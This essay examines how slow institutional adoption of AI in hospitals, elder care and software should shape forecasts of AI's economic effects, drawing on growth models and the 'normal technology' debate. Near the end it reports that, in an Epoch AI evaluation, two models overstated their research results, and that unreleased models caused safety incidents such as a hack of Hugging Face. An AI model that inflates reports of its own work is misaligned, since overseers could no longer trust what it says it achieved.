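The best evidence that AI can speed up its own introduction comes from programmers. In 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it did the work, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. GitHub, a major software-hosting service, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that the project's lead engineer estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which would make the rebuild roughly three to seven times as fast.

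This matters outside the software industry because old computer systems are one reason hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly. Narayanan lists connecting AI to existing systems among the barriers to adoption, and agents that can rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days ought to make that work much cheaper.

A rewrite is an unusually favourable case, though. The old program specifies what the new one must do, and programmers can run the same tests on both. By contrast, connecting a new tool to a hospital's records involves deciding things like who gets an alert and who must respond to it. Sumner and GitHub were also changing their own software and needed no one else's consent.

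In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and then testing it, releasing it and taking responsibility for it. AI has sped up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan also examined Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, so a person or an earlier process had already made many of the decisions.

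The 30% figure comes from a period when developers were still learning to use agents, so it is weak evidence of the limit of AI's effect. Counting releases may also understate AI's contribution, since a release can contain more than it used to. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further, claiming that better AI will never do much to speed up deciding and delivering, because people will keep moving on to harder decisions and will want a person to be accountable. They may be right about accountability, but their claim is less convincing for testing, which is a large part of delivering software and which AI already does.

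The delays in England's chest X-ray programme give a rough idea of what capable agents could do for a hospital. The answers in the table are judgements, since nobody has tested them.

| What delayed the English hospitals | Could a capable AI agent remove the delay? |
|---|---|
| Panels had too much technical material to read | Mostly, by checking each bid against the hospitals' own systems |
| Each hospital trust wanted safety documents in its own format | Yes, almost entirely |
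| Engineers had to connect the software separately at each trust | Largely, if the trust let an agent into its systems |
| Nobody had time to arrange meetings and chase approvals | Partly |
| Approval committees met infrequently | No, unless the trust let someone decide between meetings |
| Losing suppliers disputed the decisions | No, and AI makes complaints cheaper to write |
| Staff ran the software on new X-rays for a while before relying on it | Only partly, because some problems appear only with new patients |

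Agents would probably have saved these hospitals several months. Waiting for decisions would then have limited their speed, and a hospital can reduce that wait only by changing who is allowed to decide. A manager who has finished the safety file has a better reason to ask for that change than one who is still writing it, so AI may speed up institutions indirectly.

### Consent, law, physical work and trust

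Some obstacles would remain even if AI became more capable. An AI employee is useful only if the organisation gives it access to records, money and messages. The more it can do, the more damage it could cause, so greater ability can make a careful buyer slower to adopt it. Some American hospitals already fear that agents might expose patients' data. Patients may also refuse it, as may staff who expect it to increase their workload.

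Laws often require a licensed person to make or sign a decision. Being good at the job doesn't exempt an AI from these laws, but it can strengthen the case for changing them. Alexander expects AI to build up a record in jobs that need no government approval and then win permission in others. He notes that regulation delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals fits his account, but one narrow task in one state is limited evidence.

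Narayanan and Kapoor would regard some of this delay as a success. Their essay is partly a recommendation that societies use law and shared norms to keep people accountable for important decisions. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the technology writer Steve Newman reduced their position to a prediction that AI won't quickly become general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep humans in charge even when handing over control is tempting. Some countries or companies may choose differently, so a forecaster can't treat the preferred policy as a fixed limit on how fast AI spreads.

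An AI that works like a remote employee also can't do physical work. It could design a better hoist and tell care workers which resident needs help first, but a person or machine still has to lift the resident. Medical research is similarly constrained by clinical trials, which Narayanan notes often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so AI could shorten them by finding drugs with obvious benefits. Researchers would still need time to see whether patients live longer.

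Buyers take time to trust a system because it takes many cases to show that dangerous errors are rare. To be reasonably sure that a system makes such an error less than once in 10,000 cases, a buyer needs about 30,000 cases without one. Even a system that never makes the error would need that many cases to give the buyer this assurance. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day would take 300 days to collect them. A thousand such clinics could do it in less than a day by pooling their results, unless the harm takes months to appear. Shared monitoring could therefore shorten this delay more than a better model would.

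### Ways round the institution

Patients may use AI even if their hospitals are slow to adopt it. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. No committee had to approve their use, and each question costs close to nothing.

Even when a chatbot can give good answers, however, people who use it may not make good decisions. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a comparison group that used whatever they normally would at home. People often left out important details, and the chatbots didn't always ask for them. Those models date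 from 2024, and a better one might ask the right questions. But a chatbot still can't order a blood test or prescribe most medicines, so patients who act on its advice usually still need to visit a clinic.

People can also have direct access to a technology and rarely use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that releasing a product is different from diffusion. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting the right model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 1% figure as evidence of slow adoption, but the later rise is at least as good evidence that adoption can be fast, because a product change removed the obstacle at once without users having to learn anything.

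New clinics built around AI could avoid the old routines of existing hospitals, much as new factories designed around electricity avoided those of older factories. Results so far have been mixed. The American company Forward raised $100 million in 2023 for walk-in medical kiosks that used AI, and shut down a year later. Akido Labs, in California, uses AI to guide appointments run by medical assistants, and a doctor then approves the diagnosis. This saves doctors' time and does not require the law to recognise an AI as a doctor. A new clinic needs fewer changes than an old one, but it still needs the same licences and usually the same insurers.

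Competition could push the remaining organisations to follow. Newman points to Uber, which disregarded taxi laws and grew faster than companies that obeyed them. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Waymo has been the most cautious of the main American developers and leads the market. Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its own self-driving unit. A regulator can stop companies from competing by taking more risks if it makes unsafe companies pay for the harm they cause.

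Uber's passengers paid for their own rides and could judge each one at once, whereas most patients rely on an insurer to pay and can't easily tell whether a diagnosis was right. The Uber route therefore seems most likely in services that people buy for themselves and can check, such as translation, tutoring, bookkeeping and simple legal documents. Competitive pressure can also lead companies to act before AI has produced results. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

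### What elder care allows

Bypassing institutions is harder in elder care than in most industries. Older people and relatives arranging their care can already ask a chatbot about medicines, benefits and symptoms, and products such as South Korea's companion dolls reach people at home without going through a nursing home. But people with advanced dementia can't use a chatbot or consent to monitoring, so a relative or care provider has to decide for them, and most of the care they need is physical.

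In Japan, the rules on ownership, prices and staffing that limit existing nursing homes would also bind new ones. Even if AI and robots could do all the work, a new home couldn't lawfully operate without most of the usual staff or charge more for better care. Existing homes are nearly full, so they would lose few residents to it. New providers have the best opening in services that residents or their families mostly pay for themselves, such as private home care or American assisted living.

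A remote AI employee could still do a care home's office work, including rotas, records, insurance claims and messages to families. That would free some staff time without a new law, and the AI could do much of the work through software the home already has. Homes without electronic records would have to digitise first, although the AI could help with that too. Physical care would have to wait for capable robots and for evidence that they don't need constant supervision.

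### What would count against each side?

Some critics say that no evidence could count against the normal-technology view. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter asked what would refute it if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, can all pass as normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the label because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, and AI in that role hardly sounds like an ordinary tool.

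Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, but reply that it is still worth stating because believers in imminent superintelligence reject it. That only partly answers the objection. The idea that inventions have to pass through products and organisations is general enough to fit nearly any history. Their more specific claim, that this takes decades and that better AI won't shorten it much, could turn out to be false.

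Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would show that their view of AI as a normal technology is wrong. In November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI rapidly becoming superhuman, published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy such AI within a decade. The *AI 2027* forecasters' median dates for its development were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

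That test is clear, but by the time AI passed it, a forecast would be of little use. A commenter on the same forum post recalled a test that could be met sooner. In a 2025 interview, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. People could disagree about whether today's agents qualify, since they can rewrite a large program but complete only about a sixth of freelance projects.

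One of their predictions that is easier to check, made in 2025, was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus finished in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters between May and August 2026. The prediction has held so far, but the professionals led by 20 points per question about a year earlier, and the bots could soon pull ahead. That would weaken the claim that human performance is near the limit of what is possible, but it wouldn't show that offices adopt AI any faster.

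Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents mostly base their case on AI that improves itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team argue that this will begin within two to ten years and make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened, and Narayanan now says that their framework holds "unless and until" it does. Self-improvement would quickly reduce the obstacles that come from AI's shortcomings, but it would not by itself get contracts signed, licensing laws changed or patients recruited for a trial.

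Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy institute RAND propose two earlier warning signs in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Bun's rewrite would have taken one person far longer than a few weeks, but an engineer supervised it. Both signs concern ability, so they would not settle the dispute about adoption.

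The remote-employee view would be hard to defend if AI became able to complete nearly all remote projects and firms with few legal restrictions still gave it little of their work several years later. Patel could no longer attribute slow adoption to missing abilities. The normal-technology view would be hard to defend if each new generation of AI took much less time to go from purchase to heavy use, especially in old organisations that had not reorganised. Hospitals could provide evidence fairly soon by recording how long each tool spends in contracts, connection, approval and testing. Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better explanation if the total barely changes even though AI agents cut the time spent on connection and paperwork, but not if it falls from eighteen months to three.

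## How much should slow adoption change forecasts of AI's impact?

Slow adoption should push back forecasts of AI's effect on national output by years, and by more than a decade in fields such as elder care. It should hardly change forecasts of effects that need only a few users, such as AI research inside laboratories or cyberattacks. Several economic forecasts already include this delay, so forecasters should avoid counting it twice.

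### The dates inside a forecast

A prediction that AI will transform hospitals by 2035 involves at least five dates: when a model can first do the work in a laboratory, when its developer releases it, when hospitals start using it, when they use it heavily, and when their results improve. A forecaster who predicts the first date correctly can still be wrong about the last by twenty years.

Sarma and colleagues use a shorter version with three stages: capability, deployment and effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. They take the later date to include economic deployment.

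That 69-year gap is a poor estimate of adoption delay, though. Both survey questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The answers differ mainly because one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations. Sarma and colleagues themselves list the gap elsewhere as an effect of wording.

A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), also asked about ability, specifically when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. But in the institute's 2025 survey, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Experts therefore seem to expect large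 effects well before AI reaches that level of ability, so a forecaster shouldn't date AI's impact by simply adding an adoption lag to 2050.

The delay between building an AI model and releasing it may be growing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the more powerful models can be released safely. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so the account is good evidence of a debate but weaker evidence of how long any delay will last.

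In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If the next such delay lasts two years instead of two months, every later date in the forecast moves back by about two years, unless customers use the time to prepare.

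Laboratories could also sell what a model produces without releasing the model. Mills mentions products for business, science and mathematics as one way to give outsiders some access. A hospital that had adopted no AI could use a drug that a secret model had helped design, although the drug would still need trials.

### An example with three sectors

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of adoption matters. Suppose AI can cut costs in software, hospitals and elder care. The figures below are illustrative, except software's share of the American economy, which is about 2%. The years count from the release of a capable product.

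| Sector | Share of GDP | Cost saving at full use | Reaches 10% of full use | Reaches 90% of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 40% | Year 1 | Year 5 |
| Hospitals | 5% | 20% | Year 4 | Year 12 |
| Elder care | 1% | 20% | Year 8 | Year 24 |

Each sector follows the S-curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. The hospitals' eight-year rise in use matches the time American hospitals took to adopt basic electronic records. The gain in any year is the sector's share of GDP times its cost saving times the share of full use it has reached. In year 10, hospitals are at 75% of full use, so the gain is 5% × 20% × 75%, or 0.75% of GDP.

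| Gain as a percentage of GDP | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hospitals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Elder care | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.89 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.95 |

Software provides most of the gain at first, and hospitals overtake it soon after year 10. Changing the speeds gives these totals:

| Total gain as a percentage of GDP | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
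|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 0.89 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.95 |
| All sectors twice as fast | 1.58 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All sectors half as fast | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| Only hospitals twice as fast | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Only elder care twice as fast | 0.91 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

Adoption speed matters much more in the early years than later. In year 5 the fastest case gives more than four times the gain of the slowest, but by year 20 it gives only about a quarter more. A two-year delay in releasing the product would cut the year 5 total from 0.89% to 0.47% and the year 10 total from 1.58% to 1.32%.

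In the long run, the assumed cost savings matter more than the adoption speeds. Doubling all three savings would double every total, to 3.16% in year 10, while doubling the speeds would raise the year-10 total only to 1.95%. Someone forecasting the eventual size of AI's effect should therefore focus more on what AI will be able to do than on how fast it will spread. For a forecast of the next five years, adoption speed matters at least as much.

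The speed at which elder care adopts AI hardly affects total GDP, so a GDP forecast could be almost exactly right and still be no help in predicting when nursing homes will change.

The example omits 92% of the economy and keeps the savings fixed, although better AI would raise them. It also assumes that the sectors' gains can be added together, which works only while the savings are fairly small.

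### Weak links

If AI makes some tasks almost free, the tasks that stay slow limit total output. Economists call these weak links. The simplest formula is

Y = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + …)

Y is output compared with today. Each a is the share of working time that a task takes today, and each x is how many times faster that task becomes. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which eight are paperwork that AI can do and two are physical work that it can't. If AI makes the paperwork ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours and output rises to about 3.6 times today's level. Even if the paperwork becomes instant, the job still takes two hours, so output can't rise above five times today's level.

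Improving the slow task can therefore raise output more than perfecting the fast one. If paperwork were already ten times faster, a machine that doubled the speed of the physical work would cut the job to 1.8 hours and raise output to 5.6 times its original level, more than any further improvement in paperwork software alone could achieve.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They allow for the fact that people can sometimes make up for a shortage of one thing by using more of another. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is zero when tasks must come in fixed proportions. If tasks that account for a share s of today's spending become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

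(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and automating 80% of the economy again raises output fivefold. The table shows the result for other values of σ.

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
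| 80% | 2.0 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The elasticity of substitution hardly matters if AI automates only software, because the sector is too small for free software to make a country much richer, but it matters more than any other assumption when automation is close to complete. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, but nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where machines do 95% of the work.

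The 19% gain from automating all cognitive work also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who did that work do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the existing workers, the same model with σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Office workers can't all become electricians or nurses within a few years, but over two decades many could, and new workers could train for those jobs from the start. The 19% figure is therefore a better guide to the first years after automation than to its eventual effect.

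### What Jones and Tonetti predict

Jones and Tonetti tested their model on American data going back to 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

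Jones and Tonetti's estimates rely on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people in the private sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) gives 13% by 2040 for the faster case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May 2026, which shows how much the results can change between drafts. The faster simulation starts with 4.2% growth in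 2020, about twice the historical average, so the real economy is already behind it.

These simulations model almost no adoption delay of the kind that held up the English chest X-ray software. In the model, a firm switches from people to machines as soon as machines are cheaper, and growth is slow because people keep doing the weak links. But Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to seventy years of history, in which businesses took years to adopt computers and other machines, so its estimates already reflect part of the usual delay. Pushing the slower simulation back another ten years to account for slow adoption would count some of that delay twice.

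The main objection to these simulations is that AI may remove the weak links much sooner. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the remaining tasks. That is true in the model, but robots that become available in 2030 would not be widely used right away. Care homes would still have to buy them and learn to use them, and might then abandon them, as Japanese homes did with lifting machines that worked.

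Bayesian Investor's reply on elder care is stronger. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor accepts that such care may stay human, but says that economic growth doesn't depend on it. A chip factory can indeed expand without faster dementia care. Slow automation of elder care would then limit how well a country looks after its old people, and elder care would take a growing share of spending, but production elsewhere could still grow.

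In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the model itself. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas companies would direct their research at the tasks holding them back. It also can't represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey admits that these features are much easier to suggest than to model.

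A newer model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), includes some of this and divides innovation into a network of connected fields. They find that growth could keep accelerating without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both sides therefore agree that weak links slow growth, but disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

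### Low estimates and their critics

The best-known low forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024 and published it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Much as in the three-sector example, he multiplies the share of tasks AI will affect by the cost saving on each. He put that share at only about 4.6% within a decade (Fortune, 2024), and he now expects AI to raise productivity by roughly 0.55% in total over ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Dividing the second figure by the first implies an average cost saving of about 12% on the affected tasks.

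Acemoglu's 4.6% figure already assumes slow adoption. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, and assumed that businesses would find it worthwhile to use AI for only about 23% of those within ten years. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often requires a company to build a system for each job. A general chatbot needs much less of that work, so this assumption probably makes his forecast too low.

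In August 2026, American workers reported that generative AI was saving them 2.1% of their hours. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, so if employers turned all that time into output, the gain would be about 1.4%, more than twice the 0.55% Acemoglu expects in a decade. Workers probably overestimate the savings, as doctors with AI scribes did, and some of the time goes to longer breaks. But overestimates and breaks would have to account for more than 60% of the reported savings to bring the gain down to 0.55%, and most of the decade is still to come.

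Other economists get much larger estimates from similar methods. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic, using data on how people use Claude, estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Those data cover only tasks for which people already chose AI, so they are likely to overstate the gain on the rest of people's work.

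O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute most of the gap between high and low forecasts to whether the forecaster expects human-level AI. The low estimates also consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, and not their successors. So low forecasts are often reasonable estimates, but only of what businesses would gain from wider use of the AI of a few years ago.

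### Forecasts based on the computer

Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng studied how computers affected productivity in different industries. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she found productivity fell slightly for four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12, adding about 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If AI followed the same path from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its gains would become significant around 2030 and peak around 2034.

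Peng found that each dollar spent on computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data and reorganisation. Businesses now appear to be buying AI hardware faster than they bought computers, but to be reorganising more slowly. That supports forecasting a long delay in AI's impact, although official statistics miss much of the spending on reorganisation.

The PC is only one case, and the dates depend heavily on treating ChatGPT's release as the equivalent of the IBM PC's. PCs also became far more useful when the internet reached ordinary businesses in the 1990s, whereas AI already has the internet. AI should pay off sooner than Peng's dates if PCs paid off slowly mainly because the internet came late, but close to those dates if the main reason was the time businesses took to reorganise. Goldman still expects AI to raise productivity growth meaningfully within the next decade.

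Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, thinks the payoff has already begun. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* In Fortune (2026), he said the country was entering a "harvest phase", but that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth. The Decoder notes that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure may explain some of the GDP growth.

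AI was probably not used enough at work to explain the whole 1.3-point acceleration. Workers said AI saved them extra time in the year to early 2026, but even if employers had turned all of it into output, it would account for only 0.6 points. The rest would have to come from effects that workers don't notice, such as whole processes that agents now run, or from causes unrelated to AI.

Businesses expect AI's effects to grow. In a talk summarised by Princeton (2026), the economist Nick Bloom said executives thought AI had added 0.24% to their sales over the past three years and expected it to add 2.25% over the next three. AI companies are betting on much larger effects. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes Jessica and Jonathan Wachter's calculation of the growth needed to justify current spending on data centres. In their scenarios, GDP in 2030 would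 be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher. Even the lowest figure would require businesses to adopt AI much faster than they adopted computers. The spending shows what investors believe, and they could be right about the technology but wrong about the timing.

### Effects that need few users

National productivity changes only when millions of people work differently, but some important effects need only one organisation or even one person. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased version of Claude. No other organisation had to buy anything or retrain its staff.

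AI research may be the most important case. An AI laboratory builds the model, employs the people who use it and owns the computers it runs on, so it needs no outside supplier, regulator or insurer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow about 32-fold in the 18 months that one English hospital network took to start using its chest X-ray software.

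Models are much weaker at inventing new research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are harder to interpret.

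Weak links exist inside laboratories too. If coding takes half of a research team's time and becomes instant, the team works twice as fast at most. Choosing good experiments and waiting for computers to run them would then limit its progress. Better models could take over choosing the experiments, but the wait would still depend on how much computing power the company has.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, meaning rapid improvement once AI does much of the research, includes this feedback. According to Sarma and colleagues, under a wide range of the model's assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace researchers in only a few years. The result depends mostly on how quickly AI is assumed to automate research tasks, and nobody has independently replicated the model. Still, slow adoption in hospitals is no evidence against the model, and evidence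 like Epoch AI's is far more relevant.

Harm can also come from a few users. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can disrupt a whole system. His examples are an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system or a laboratory that handles viruses. Attackers don't need a safety committee's approval to use AI, and one successful attack is enough to cause harm.

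Defence against cyberattacks depends on wide adoption. Suppose AI finds a flaw in software that 100 hospitals use, and each has a 95% chance of installing the fix within a month. The chance that all 100 have done so is only 0.6%, and an attacker needs just one that hasn't. Slow adoption therefore increases the risk of a successful attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

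Keeping a model inside a laboratory delays misuse by outsiders, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Governments can therefore introduce different policies at different times. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing the timing of safety and security measures on what AI can do, because dangerous abilities can matter before many people use them. Policies on jobs and training can follow measured changes in the economy, which usually give more warning. A ministry that waited for AI's effects to appear in productivity statistics before protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks would probably act too late.
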